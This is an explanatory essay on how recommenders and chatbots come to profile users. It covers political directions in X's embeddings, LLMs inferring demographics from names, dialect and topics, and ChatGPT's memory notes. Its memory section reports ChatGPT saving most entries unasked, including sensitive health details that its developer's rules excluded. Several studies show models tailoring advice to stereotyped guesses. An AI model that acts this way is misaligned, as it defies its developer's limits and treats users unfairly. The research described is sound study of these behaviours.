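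The researchers measured the connection by calculating how many standard deviations users at each point on the political scale were from the average on each number, then averaging these distances across the scale. The two political numbers scored 0.59 and 0.94. For age and gender, the highest scores on any of the 12 numbers were 0.16 and 0.14. Further checks on the two political numbers gave 0.45 for language and 0.40 for interest in ecology, although interest in ecology overlaps with politics.

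Another test used the websites of 440 French media outlets, which other researchers had already grouped by the links between them. Left-wing outlets were 1.77 standard deviations above average on the left-wing number. On the right-wing number, the highest-scoring groups were "Identitarian" outlets, at 1.18 standard deviations above average, and right-wing outlets, at 0.81.

The researchers wrote the objective and chose the data, so no hidden political label can explain the result. Their study is therefore the clearer evidence that training can produce a political profile without an instruction to do so. However, they were looking for such a profile, and an earlier study, *Discovering ideological structures in representation learning spaces in recommender systems*, had already searched for such patterns. It is therefore much better established that nobody instructed the system to build the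 profile than that nobody foresaw it.

Both studies also involve unusually political people. Faverjon and colleagues drew their users from people who followed enough politicians for their views to be estimated, and the labelled users in the X study followed at least three members of parliament. Faverjon and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since such people's behaviour fits a left-right scale well. But politics may take up less of the embedding on a network where most people post about other topics, such as football.

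Neither study proves that political views cause a user's position in the embedding. Faverjon and colleagues acknowledge that no set of controls can cover every alternative explanation. Religion or region, for example, might influence both how people vote and what they share. Even then, a user's position would predict their politics, and anyone with access to the embedding could use it to make that prediction.

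### Removing the direction

To remove a trait, an investigator subtracts each user's projection along its direction:

**x**′ = **x** − (**x** · **w**)**w**

Clara's projection is 2, so her new position is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Its inner product with **w** is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the political direction no longer distinguishes her from anyone else. The table adds Denis and two accounts that the system could recommend. One belongs to a right-wing columnist who sometimes writes about cycling, and the other to a left-wing writer who writes almost entirely about cycling.

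| User or account | Position | Projection | Position after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Denis | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Right-wing columnist | (1, 0.5) | 1 | (0.4, −0.3) |
| Left-wing cycling writer | (1, −2) | −1 | (1.6, −1.2) |

Before politics is removed, Clara scores 2.5 with the columnist and 0 with the cycling writer, so the system recommends the columnist. Afterwards she scores 0.5 with the columnist and 2 with the cycling writer, so it recommends the cycling writer. Denis gets the cycling writer both times. Clara and Denis share an interest in cycling, and the system treats them identically once politics is removed.

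A real embedding may hold political information along several directions, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti repeated the search and subtraction until the strongest remaining correlation could be explained by chance. They then generated 50 recommendations per user with the original and altered embeddings.

The altered version recommended accounts from a wider political range, and the spread of their left-right positions rose by 0.477 standard deviations. The topics hardly changed, with a similarity of 0.948 out of 1 between the old and new suggestions, and the recommended accounts matched users' interest in news about as well as before.

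The claim that removal preserved relevance is based on this result, which measures relevance by topic. But someone who wants to read about taxes may not want to read about them from the opposing political side. The altered embedding was also 20.6% less informative about which recommendations X had actually made. A platform might therefore lose some accuracy by removing the profile, even if its suggestions stayed on the same subjects.

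Faverjon and colleagues got the opposite result for diversity. As they gradually reduced the two political numbers to zero, the suggested websites became less politically varied. Users had been sharing a mixture of partisan and mainstream sites, and without the political numbers the recommender suggested mostly mainstream ones. Accuracy fell by between 0.02 for right-wing users and 0.11 for far-left users, compared with an overall score of 0.35. The researchers call these losses marginal, but the one for far-left users looks substantial.

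The results may differ because of the sources available to recommend. Large mainstream news sites attract readers of all views and can replace partisan sites in recommendations, but the X study may not have included accounts with similarly mixed audiences. Removing a political profile therefore does not reliably broaden what people see.

### Whether X's recommender uses politics

A correlation with politics doesn't by itself show that a recommender uses politics. For a system that ranks by inner products, though, the score splits into two parts:

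**x** · **y** = (**x** · **w**)(**y** · **w**) + **x**′ · **y**′

Here **y** is the account's position. Clara's original score with the columnist is 2 × 1 from politics plus 0.5 from everything else. When accounts differ along the political direction, the politics part affects their scores and can change their order.

Changing the embedding tests this more directly. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) strengthened a feature associated with the director David Lynch in a film recommender, and users' embeddings moved towards his films. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran a similar test by removing attributes. Removing left-right politics changed the set of recommended accounts more than removing any other attribute they tried.

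That test shows that the reconstruction uses the political direction, but it doesn't show that X's live system does. The 20.6% loss is the best evidence about the live system, because it means the removed directions had helped predict what X actually recommended. Those directions may also have carried other information, so politics may not account for all of the loss.

The live system also differed from the reconstruction in ways that outsiders can't fully check. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti gave each user one position in the embedding, but El-Kishky and colleagues found that Twitter's suggestions improved when each user had several, one for each main interest. The share of relevant accounts in the top 50 rose from 2.06% to 8.79%. X also applied rules after ranking, including some for moderation and variety.

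Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reply that the recommendations they recorded had already passed through those rules and still showed a political pattern. They add that if some of X's data is enough to learn users' politics, the full system must be able to learn them too. The first reply is more persuasive because it is based on what X recommended, while the second is about what X's system could learn.

The volunteers are another possible source of error. The researchers recruited them through newspapers, radio and adverts on Twitter, and offered an analysis of the political diversity of their feeds, which would appeal most to people interested in politics. Those who answered a survey tended to be left-leaning men over 35.

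To test how much the choice of volunteers mattered, the researchers rebuilt the embedding from particular groups and measured how well it matched the original, with 1 as a perfect match. Using only left-leaning volunteers gave 0.611 and using only those over 35 gave 0.552, compared with about 0.85 when they repeated the training on all the data. Smaller samples would lower the match anyway, but the choice of volunteers clearly affects the details. The plug-in also missed recommendations on phones. When the researchers added artificial recommendations to imitate the missing data, the match was at least 0.82, but they couldn't tell from these whether X's phone app worked differently.

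Neither study measured how such recommendations affect people's opinions. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) covers a 2023 experiment with nearly 5,000 American users, in which the algorithmic feed shifted political attitudes and switching back to a chronological feed had no comparable effect. The algorithmic feed could shift attitudes whether or not it held a profile of each user's politics.

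PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that in January 2026 X released a new feed algorithm built on the architecture of Grok-1, an xAI language model. According to xAI's published description of the code, *X algorithm*, it predicts engagement from a user's history and has no hand-engineered features. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data end in May 2024, so the 0.887 applies to the older recommender. The new one also predicts behaviour, so it could encode politics for the same reason, but removing the profile could be harder. Subtracting projections removes only information that lies along straight lines, which is enough when a system ranks by inner products. A Grok-style model can combine its inputs in more complicated ways and might recover a user's politics from what remains.

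## Chatbots that infer and record personal traits

A recommender needs a record of what people do before it can group them with similar people. A chatbot needs much less, because the text it was trained on links names, hobbies and ways of speaking to other facts about people. Two users who ask for the same advice in their first conversation may get different answers because one mentioned ballet and the other wrestling. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can also store notes about their users, so a remark in one conversation may affect answers in later ones.

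### How researchers detect a guess

The simplest test is to ask a chatbot to describe the user, but this can prompt it to guess. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) also used indirect questions, such as how the user should introduce themselves in an email signature. The models inferred demographic traits from stereotypical cues in the paper's synthetic conversations.

Another method is to write two conversations that are identical except for a cue, such as a mention of a festival, and end both with the same request. If the answers differ consistently, the cue caused the difference. But the chatbot may not have inferred anything about the user, since mentioning a festival might lead to festive answers whoever the user is.

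Researchers can also look inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. These can vary along a direction that corresponds to a trait, as a recommender's embeddings do. A simple classifier, called a probe, can learn to predict the trait from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the trait, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers remove the direction as the model answers and see whether the answer changes.

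### Film recommendations

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, combined matched conversations, activations and removal. They had GPT-4o write 50 sets of five-turn conversations. Every version in a set covered the same topics, but in some versions each user turn contained a cue associated with a group, such as a food, a hobby or a cultural reference, while the neutral version had filler instead. None of these versions named the group, and all ended by asking for five films.

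The researchers tested cues for nine groups on five fairly small open models. Cues associated with Black people and with children changed the recommendations on all five models, while cues associated with White people changed them on none. The number of groups with a significant change ranged from four on Qwen3-8B to seven on three of the other models. The models may treat White users as the default, or the cues for that group may have been weaker.

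Yan and colleagues measured the change in two ways. One was how far the films' plot summaries moved in meaning. The other was the share of the five films that GPT-4o associated with the group, so going from no such films to two would be a change of 0.4. They then compared these changes with a signal inside the model:

signal = length of (activations with cue − activations without cue) ÷ length of activations for the request alone

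Suppose a layer has only two activations, which are (3, 5) with the cue and (3, 2) without it. The difference is (0, 3), which has length 3. If the activations for the film request alone are (6, 8), their length is 10 and the signal is 3/10, or 0.3.

Across the 50 pairs of conversations, the films tended to change more when the signal was stronger. The highest correlation was 0.87, for Asian cues on Llama-3-8B. For Black cues, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 on the plot measure, depending on the model, and for White cues it never exceeded 0.34. Some correlation is expected because a model computes its answer from its activations, so a cue that barely changes them can't change the answer much.

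The removal test is more informative. It uses the same subtraction that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti applied to their reconstruction of X's recommender, with an added strength α:

**h**′ = **h** − α(**h** · **v**)**v**

Here **h** is the list of activations and **v** is the direction associated with the cue. If the projection **h** · **v** is 2, a strength of 1 reduces it to 0, which removes the signal. A strength of 5 takes it to 2 − 10 = −8, well past neutral.

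At strength 5, removing the race direction from Qwen3-8B lowered the share of race-associated films by 0.128 in conversations that also had age cues, or about two fewer such films across three lists of five. Subtracting a random direction had almost no effect, so the drop depended on the learned direction. But strength 5 overshoots, so the result is better evidence that the direction can control recommendations than that the model's original use of it explains the whole change. The intervention was also imprecise. It significantly reduced the targeted content in seven of the 18 settings with two kinds of cue, and did so without affecting the other kind in only three.

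Telling the models to ignore demographics worked less well, and on Mistral-7B it sometimes moved the recommendations towards the stereotype. A developer who adds such an instruction can't assume it has stopped the personalisation.

These results don't show whether the models identified the user's race. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa, a holiday that celebrates African American culture, may get films with Black leads because the model represents the user as Black, or because the holiday and the films appear in similar texts. Only in the first case would the model have inferred an attribute. Yan and colleagues say that their design can't distinguish the two, and they don't claim that the models infer identity. They also note that some adaptation may be welcome, since a child should probably get films suitable for children.

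### Names, jobs and sports

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) give better evidence that models represent the user. They wrote 2,500 prompts in which users stated their gender, race and class, and trained probes on the activations of four open models. Each prompt also described someone else with different traits, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so the probes had to follow the user's traits rather than any trait mentioned.

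They then applied the same probes to conversations in which users gave only indirect cues. When users gave a first name, the probe for the French model Magistral separated typically male from typically female names almost perfectly. When users gave an occupation, the gender reading on Qwen3 correlated at 0.866 with the share of women in that occupation in the United States. Readings of class were less accurate, and their correlations with hourly wages ranged from 0.396 to 0.701 on the three larger models.

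These associations plausibly come from the training text. The developers of OLMo, one of the four models, have published its training data, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could estimate how often the text described women in each occupation. These estimates had a correlation of 0.795 with the model's gender readings. The text already connected nursing with women, so nobody had to build that connection into OLMo deliberately. The researchers describe this as a correlation rather than proof of cause.

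They tested whether such associations affect advice by putting a user's favourite sports in the system prompt, the background instructions a chatbot receives, as if the chatbot had remembered them. When choosing between a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female occupation, GPT-5 recommended the male one in 82.7% of cases if the sports were associated with men and 62.5% if they were associated with women. In a separate test, GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often to users with female-sounding names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting over twice as often to users with male-sounding names.

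GPT-5 refused more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context instead, presumably because OpenAI had trained it not to base such advice on gender. If so, the gap between the sports conflicts with what OpenAI wanted, which is good evidence that nobody intended it. It is weaker evidence that nobody could have foreseen it, because a developer who trains a model to refuse requests that state a gender already knows that gendered advice is a risk.

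The evidence linking the hidden gender reading to the career advice is indirect. Outsiders can't read GPT-5's activations. The researchers changed the open models' answers by adding or subtracting a direction, but the answers they describe were guesses about the user's name and parents' country of origin, not career advice. A model could also associate ballet with nursing because of its training text, without representing the user as a woman.

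### Questions with no cue

*DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) audited 18 models using 212 questions such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" It asked each model to infer the asker's likely gender, race, wealth, education and type of area. The questions contained no cues to these traits, so the right response was to decline.

GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed the asker's personal traits almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. When they guessed, most models assumed the asker was male, White, urban, well off and well educated. Larger models were not reliably more cautious than smaller ones, so the difference probably comes from how developers train them.

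The audit prompted the models to reason about these traits, so it measures whether a model declines to guess when it has no evidence. It can't show that models make the same guesses when a user only asks about cruises. A model that assumes nearly every user lives in a city has learned nothing about any particular user, although it may still treat rural users badly.

Panda and colleagues addressed the first problem with a smaller test on three models. They compared each model's ordinary answer with the answers it gave when told that the user was a man or a woman. The ordinary answer was slightly closer to the answer for the gender the model had guessed. For questions that GPT-4.1 Mini had attributed to men, the average distance was 0.93 from the answer for a man and 0.96 from the answer for a woman. The model may silently guess the user's gender and answer accordingly, but the subject of a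 question could also produce both the guess and the style of the answer, without one leading to the other.

When the researchers told the models to abstain when they lacked evidence, most guesses about gender and race disappeared, so developers can suppress most stated guesses with a simple instruction. But the film study found that telling a model to ignore demographics doesn't reliably remove a cue's effect on the answer itself.

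### When the cue changes, so does the result

If a model infers a trait and acts on it, any clear enough sign of the trait should have much the same effect. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts that asked for medical, legal or salary advice. They signalled that a user was Black or White through a name, an earlier conversation, an explicit label or, for Black users, African American English. They wrote the questions so that race should make no difference to the answer.

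The cue they used to signal race mattered more than which race they signalled. The changes in the answers had a correlation of about 0.98 when they used the same cue for different groups, but about 0.66 when they used different cues for the same group. They compared three models on three kinds of advice, and in eight of the nine combinations at least two cues gave significant racial differences in opposite directions. A researcher who tested only names could therefore report that a model favours one group, while another who tested only dialect could report the reverse.

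The researchers also asked each model to state the user's race. GPT-5.2 correctly identified 99.3% of Black users when their race was explicitly labeled, but only 8.6% to 35.6% from their names, depending on the list. Every model identified fewer than 2% from earlier conversations. OLMo-2 never identified a user as Black from African American English, yet the dialect changed its answers more than those of any other model. A user's dialect can therefore change how a model treats them even when the model shows no sign of having guessed their race.

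One of their results supports the view that models do act on guesses. In seven of the nine combinations, the race the model guessed helped to predict its advice, and in those seven it had a larger effect than the race the researchers had signalled. GPT-5.2's salary recommendations differed by about $1,239 depending on whether it guessed that the user was Black or White. The signalled race made a difference of $238, which could have been chance. The model gave its guess in answer to a separate question, so the guess may reflect something in the prompt that also affected the advice.

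*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested age and gender as well as race, on seven models and eight tasks, which gave 24 comparisons for each kind of cue. The table shows how many comparisons had significant differences between groups for three of the six cues tested.

| How the model received the cue | Comparisons with significant differences |
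|---|---|
| A name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| A real person's earlier conversation | 9 of 24 |
| A direct statement by the user | 20 of 24 |

Models react most when users state a trait, which requires no inference. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat such a statement as a request for a tailored answer, even if the user didn't mean it that way. The middle row is the most relevant to unintended profiling, because real users leave a conversation history whether or not they say who they are. That row also shows significant differences, but in fewer than half the comparisons.

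### Traits or topics

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues examined which parts of a real conversation history change a chatbot's advice in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026). They added questions about salaries, benefits, politics, law and medicine to more than 34,000 conversations from people who had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other traits.

The differences between groups were small. Where they were significant, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest recommended salaries was about $360 on average and $571 at most. Individual conversations could change the recommendation by up to $20,000. The topics people had discussed best predicted the advice. Llama 3.1, for example, recommended higher salaries to people who had discussed luxury travel and lower salaries to people who had discussed budgets or job searches.

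The table gives the average difference between the salaries that Gemma 3 recommended to the two users in each pair.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds about $180 to the difference, while changing the group adds $14 or less.

The models were also bad at inferring the traits of the people who wrote the conversations. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to choose the writer's traits from a list. It did better than always guessing the most common answer on only two of the seven traits, gender and English proficiency. Probes on two smaller models usually beat simple baselines but were still inaccurate.

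Topics can still produce group differences because groups discuss different things. Younger users discuss job searches more often, and discussing a job search lowers the recommended salary, so younger users get slightly lower recommendations even if the model has not inferred their age. However, when the researchers added topics to their statistical model, the influence of demographic traits typically fell by only about 14%, so topics explain part of the small group differences but not all of them.

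These results weaken the claim that chatbots routinely work out users' demographics and act on them. The experiments with Kwanzaa and ballet show what models can do with cues chosen for their strong associations, and most real conversations contain fewer such cues. But the conversations in the topic study were short exchanges by paid participants, many of whom started from a set prompt. People reveal much more over months of use, particularly to a chatbot that keeps notes.

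### What ChatGPT writes down

A memory entry is a note about a user that a chatbot stores and consults in later conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) used European privacy law, which entitles people to a copy of their data, to obtain real entries. They analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested their data and donated it. The participants were recruited through the research platform Prolific, and all had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations. Most lived in Europe or the United States, and 58 were men.

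ChatGPT saves a note by calling a tool named "bio", which leaves a trace in the user's data. The researchers followed these traces back to the messages that triggered them and found 2,050 entries from 65 of the participants.

To find out whether the user or ChatGPT had initiated each entry, the researchers searched the user's message for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained one. ChatGPT created the other 96% of entries without a detected request. The true share may be a little lower, because the search could miss requests worded differently, and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in languages other than English. But the gap between 4% and 96% is too large for missed requests to explain much of it.

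The researchers then gave GPT-4o the GDPR's definitions and had it label every entry. It found personal data in 28% of them and put 7% in the special categories that the law protects more strictly, such as health, religion and political opinions. Health was the most common special category, and one entry recorded that the user had rheumatoid arthritis. More than half the participants had at least one entry in a special category.

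These legal labels are rough. Two of the researchers checked 100 entries by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. The 28% figure is also probably too low legally, because the GDPR defines personal data broadly enough that a note such as "User likes Nirvana" in somebody's account would normally qualify.

GPT-4o also looked for mental states, using a psychological scheme with categories such as emotions, desires, intentions and beliefs. It found them in 52% of entries, and human checkers agreed with it 93% of the time. But desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, appeared in 73% of these entries, while emotions appeared in 14%. One entry described a user who had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family, and another described a fear of failure over career decisions.

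Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the ChatGPT memories they studied are directly grounded in what the user had said. That figure measures how much the wording of the memories overlaps with the user's history, which includes earlier memories. The overlap with just the message that triggered each memory was 47%. Some of the agreement may therefore come from ChatGPT repeating its own memories, and shared wording doesn't guarantee that a memory is true.

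A separate check is more useful for telling records from inferences. GPT-4o judged how well the user's history supported each entry:

| Support for the entry | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported | 4% |

Most entries record something the user disclosed, which is data collection rather than inference. About one in seven goes beyond that. After a user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, ChatGPT recorded that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. The Nirvana entry came from a request for similar bands, and GPT-4o rated it weakly supported. Some of the entries GPT-4o rated unsupported came from uploaded files that it couldn't see. The meal and Nirvana entries are mild examples, but they are inferred attributes that ChatGPT stored without being asked.

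### Memory as a deliberate feature

One could object that none of this is accidental. OpenAI built memory so that ChatGPT would record facts about its users, and the entries show the feature working as intended.

OpenAI intended to build a system that keeps personal notes, but it didn't decide what to write about each person. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI explained in its documentation in January 2026 that ChatGPT may save, without the user having to ask, details that could be useful in future conversations. The model applies that general test to each message. Similarly, a company that tells its receptionists to write down anything useful about customers has chosen to collect personal information without choosing to record that a particular customer is lonely.

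According to the same documentation, OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless a user explicitly asks it to. The researchers also cite an unofficial copy of GPT-5's system prompt and list race, religion and health among the information that ChatGPT may not store unprompted.

The participants' requests can't account for all the sensitive entries. Seven percent of 2,050 is about 144 entries, and users had made only 84 detected requests of any kind. Even if all 84 had concerned sensitive information, about 60 sensitive entries would remain. GPT-4o's labels are too unreliable for an exact count, and some entries may be older than the rules. Still, it seems likely that ChatGPT sometimes stored information that OpenAI had told it to leave out.

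Those entries are the best evidence here of profiling that goes against the builder's wishes. OpenAI presumably foresaw that the system might store health details, since it wrote a rule against it. By contrast, OpenAI wanted the system to record ordinary details such as a user's taste in music, even if no employee chose the words of each entry.

It is also hard to predict what the system will save. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to get ChatGPT to save political views to memory on new accounts. They repeated four statements about abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes up to ten times, and ChatGPT saved nothing. They then argued for abortion rights in a longer discussion, and it saved a detailed note after eight prompts. In a new chat immediately afterwards, it saved support for diversity programmes from a single sentence. On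 another account, 11 prompts in favour of gun rights produced no entry. If researchers trying to create an entry can't tell what will work, ordinary users can hardly know when they are adding to their profile.

In 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory beyond these notes, letting it refer to all of a user's past conversations, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu describe this as a second kind of memory, based on insights from the chat history, and found no explanation in OpenAI's help pages of how the system selects these insights. The figures from the study of 2,050 entries cover only notes saved through the "bio" tool, not whatever ChatGPT draws from old conversations. Users can review and delete saved notes, but these notes give them an incomplete picture of what may shape an answer.

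### How stored profiles change answers

Once a chatbot has a profile of a user, it may use that profile where it isn't relevant. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined this with a standard test of emotional understanding. Reviewers had removed nine of its 42 questions because the answers might reasonably depend on a person's background. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion, and the model has to choose what he most likely feels. The correct answer is joy, regardless of who the user is.

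The researchers wrote two versions of 30 user profiles. One version described a user with wealth, good connections and other advantages, and the other described a user with few resources and more obstacles. They put each profile in the system prompt as the model's memory of the user and asked the model the same questions with and without it.

The profiles significantly changed the scores of 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them.

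| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.85 | 64.91 | 62.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.91 | 80.10 | 77.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.85 | 81.62 | 76.57 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54.55 | 54.08 | 54.23 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.64 | 69.92 | 69.49 |

The count of 11 includes very different effects. Llama 3.2 lost about 20 points, whereas Phi-4-mini lost less than half a point, and GPT-OSS improved. On six models, including the first three in the table, scores were significantly lower for disadvantaged users than for advantaged ones, but Qwen2.5 7B had the opposite gap. Having any profile often affected scores more than the kind of profile did. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an advantaged profile lowered the score by almost 11 points, and a disadvantaged one lowered it by less than three points more.

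The researchers read the written reasoning behind wrong answers and found that most of the models had brought the user's background into questions about other people, such as one about Kevin's promotion. The profiles were invented and much more detailed than a typical ChatGPT note, so the effect may be a different size with real memories. The experiment also didn't test whether models would infer such profiles themselves.

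Karadal and Keküllüoğlu used ChatGPT's real memory, though on a much smaller scale. They asked their accounts eight questions on subjects other than the four already discussed in those accounts. Answers to the account with conservative views in its memory referred more to "economy" and "local", while answers to the liberal account referred more to "democracy" and "global". Entering the views as custom instructions, a setting where users tell ChatGPT about themselves, had a similar effect. These results are suggestive rather than precise, because there were only eight questions and ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

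A developer who gives a chatbot a memory intends it to affect answers, and a user who has mentioned being vegetarian will want it to affect recipes. But probably no one wanted a user's wealth to affect the answer to a question about Kevin. Fang and colleagues reduced the problem in two small models by training them on 500 examples in which the better answer did not use irrelevant facts about the user. Gemma-2-2B's score with profiles rose from 53.3% to 63.7%, and its scores for advantaged users went from 5.5 points higher than for disadvantaged users to 2.3 points lower. The model also became somewhat worse at following instructions. In this case, the profile affected answers by default, and the developers had to do extra work to prevent it.

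## When an inference violates privacy if nobody asked for it or reads it

ChatGPT's note that a user felt lonely may stay in the user's account for years without anyone at OpenAI opening it. X's engineers can't see someone's politics in a list of 256 numbers unless they search for the political direction. In both cases a system holds sensitive information about a person that nobody has read. Some philosophers think this already reduces the person's privacy, while others think it only puts their privacy at risk.

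Part of the disagreement is over the word "violate". Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, say that a person's privacy is "lost" when someone learns about them by chance, for example from a paper that blows out of a window, and "violated" only when someone deliberately tries to learn what they shouldn't. By this definition, an accident can't violate anyone's privacy, so no evidence about recommenders or chatbots could change the answer. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, avoid the problem by asking what diminishes privacy. If a stranger finds a patient's records on a train, the patient has less privacy whether or not anyone meant to leave them there.

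### Three accounts of privacy

One account explains privacy in terms of access. Ruth Gavison, in *Privacy and the Limits of Law* (1980), describes privacy as a limit on how much others know about a person, how much attention they give that person and how physically close they can get. Register and colleagues put Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Right to Privacy* (1975) in the same group, although Thomson's main claim was that the right to privacy is a bundle of other rights, such as rights over one's body and property. If access requires a person to learn something, an inference that nobody reads does not violate privacy on this account.

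Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) defines privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and how far others learn about them. The hypothetical music service steers Ana towards hymns. Suppose she goes to church but never chose to tell the company. On Westin's account, she has arguably lost some privacy as soon as the software infers that she does.

Thomson raised a well-known objection to this view. Suppose a woman's neighbour invents an X-ray device that lets him see through walls. The woman can no longer control who looks at her at home, but Thomson thinks the neighbour doesn't violate her right to privacy until he points the device at her house. The analogy fits a company that stores listening histories and could train a model on them but hasn't. It fits the music service less well, because training has already extracted the pattern.

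Helen Nissenbaum argues in *Privacy in Context* (2010) that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of its setting, a standard she calls contextual integrity. Judging a flow requires knowing who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what type of information it is, and what rule governs its transmission. For example, a doctor may pass a patient's diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

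An inference doesn't fit this scheme neatly, because nobody sends it. Ana's app sends a list of songs, and the information about her religion first appears inside the company. One could apply the theory by saying that the type of information has changed, because listeners expect a music service to know their taste in music but not their faith. That wouldn't automatically make the inference wrong, since Nissenbaum also considers whether a departure from the norms serves the purpose of the setting and people's other interests. A hospital system that detects signs of an undiagnosed illness in a routine blood test might be acceptable, even if nobody had requested the check.

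### Whether a machine can reduce privacy by itself

Elliott and Soifer argue that an AI system doesn't reduce anyone's privacy just by profiling them. Kevin Macnish takes a similar view in *Mass Surveillance: A Private Affair?* (2020), where he denies that a camera's recording counts as access. Elliott and Soifer's argument runs as follows:

1. Privacy protects people's interest in how others perceive them.
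2. Only an observer that attaches meaning to what it observes can form such a perception.
3. AI systems don't attach meaning to what they observe.
4. So an AI system's profile doesn't reduce a person's privacy until someone who can understand it reads it.

To show that privacy is about more than harm, Elliott and Soifer borrow the philosopher Tony Doyle's "perfect voyeur", who watches someone but never uses what he learns to harm them. Most people would say that he still invades their privacy. Elliott and Soifer argue that this is because people shape how others see them by choosing what to reveal, and the voyeur takes away that choice. But Westin could explain the case equally well, because the victim never agreed to be watched. The example therefore doesn't show that perception matters more than control.

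Elliott and Soifer base the link between perception and understanding on a comparison with a neighbour's cat. Few people mind if the cat watches them through a window, but many would mind if its owner did. Elliott and Soifer think this is because the owner understands what they see. However, a cat also can't record what it sees, tell anyone about it or use it to make decisions about people, which may be why people don't mind the cat watching.

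The example of a parrot helps to separate these explanations. A parrot doesn't understand the words it repeats, yet a couple might not want one in the room during a private argument. Elliott and Soifer could reply that the couple are worried about a person hearing the parrot later, which is the kind of risk Elliott and Soifer accept. If nobody will ever hear the parrot, most of the worry disappears. This reply works for information that a machine only stores, but it hardly applies to a machine that makes decisions.

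The premise that AI systems don't attach meaning to information is harder to defend for chatbots than for recommenders. Elliott and Soifer's April 2022 article predates ChatGPT and covers mass surveillance and credit scores. A current chatbot can tell a user that they sound lonely and explain which remarks gave that impression. Whether this amounts to understanding is disputed. Register and colleagues leave the question open and distinguish "weak access", where a system acquires personal information, from "strong access", where a subject perceives or understands it. If chatbots can have strong access, they can reduce privacy even if no human reads their inferences. The premise remains plausible for X's older recommender, which multiplied and added lists of numbers.

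Even weak access can affect people. Register and colleagues point out that an algorithm can use personal information to refuse someone a job or a mortgage with no human involved. The applicant loses the mortgage whether or not anything understood the application. Elliott and Soifer agree and use a refused loan as an example, but they call it damage to a "security interest" (an interest in not coming to harm) rather than to privacy.

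This dispute affects what a company has to justify, although it is partly about labels. If only security is at stake, the music service could answer a complaint from Ana by showing that no employee can read her profile and that the hymns did her no harm. If privacy means control, she can still object that she never agreed to the inference.

### Four cases

The accounts come apart when applied to particular inferences. In the table, "access" means that a person learns something, as Elliott and Soifer require.

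| Case | Access | Control | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct guess that the system never uses | No loss, only a risk | Loss | Depends on whether people expect the system to hold such information |
| A correct guess that changes recommendations | No loss unless someone works it out | Loss | Depends on whether the trait is an acceptable basis for the recommendations |
| A false guess that the system acts on | No loss, as nobody learns anything | Loss of control over the use of the person's data | Depends on the use, even though the guess is false |
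| A guess that staff read or a leak exposes | Loss | Loss, which began earlier | Almost certainly a breach |

Suppose Ana closes her account and her old numbers remain on a backup drive that nobody consults. It is hard to say what she has lost, and the most natural answer comes from the access view, which holds that she loses no privacy unless someone reads them. A defender of the control view can reply that Ana can't ask the company to delete an inference she doesn't know about, but that seems a reason to tell her about it rather than evidence of a serious loss.

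If Ana keeps her account, the service continues to choose music partly according to her religion. The inference then affects her life slightly, and the access account of privacy doesn't address that effect. A flatmate who sees her suggestions could also guess her religion, even if no employee ever opens her profile.

Now suppose the service wrongly classifies Ben as a churchgoer, so nobody has learned a fact about him. If it only recommends choral music he doesn't want, he has little to complain about, but an insurer whose system wrongly classified him as a smoker could charge him more. This looks more like unfair treatment than a loss of privacy. But if an employee then reads the entry and believes it, Ben has a privacy complaint under Elliott and Soifer's theory, because someone now perceives him in a way he did not choose. A theory based on perception should therefore cover false beliefs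 as well as true ones.

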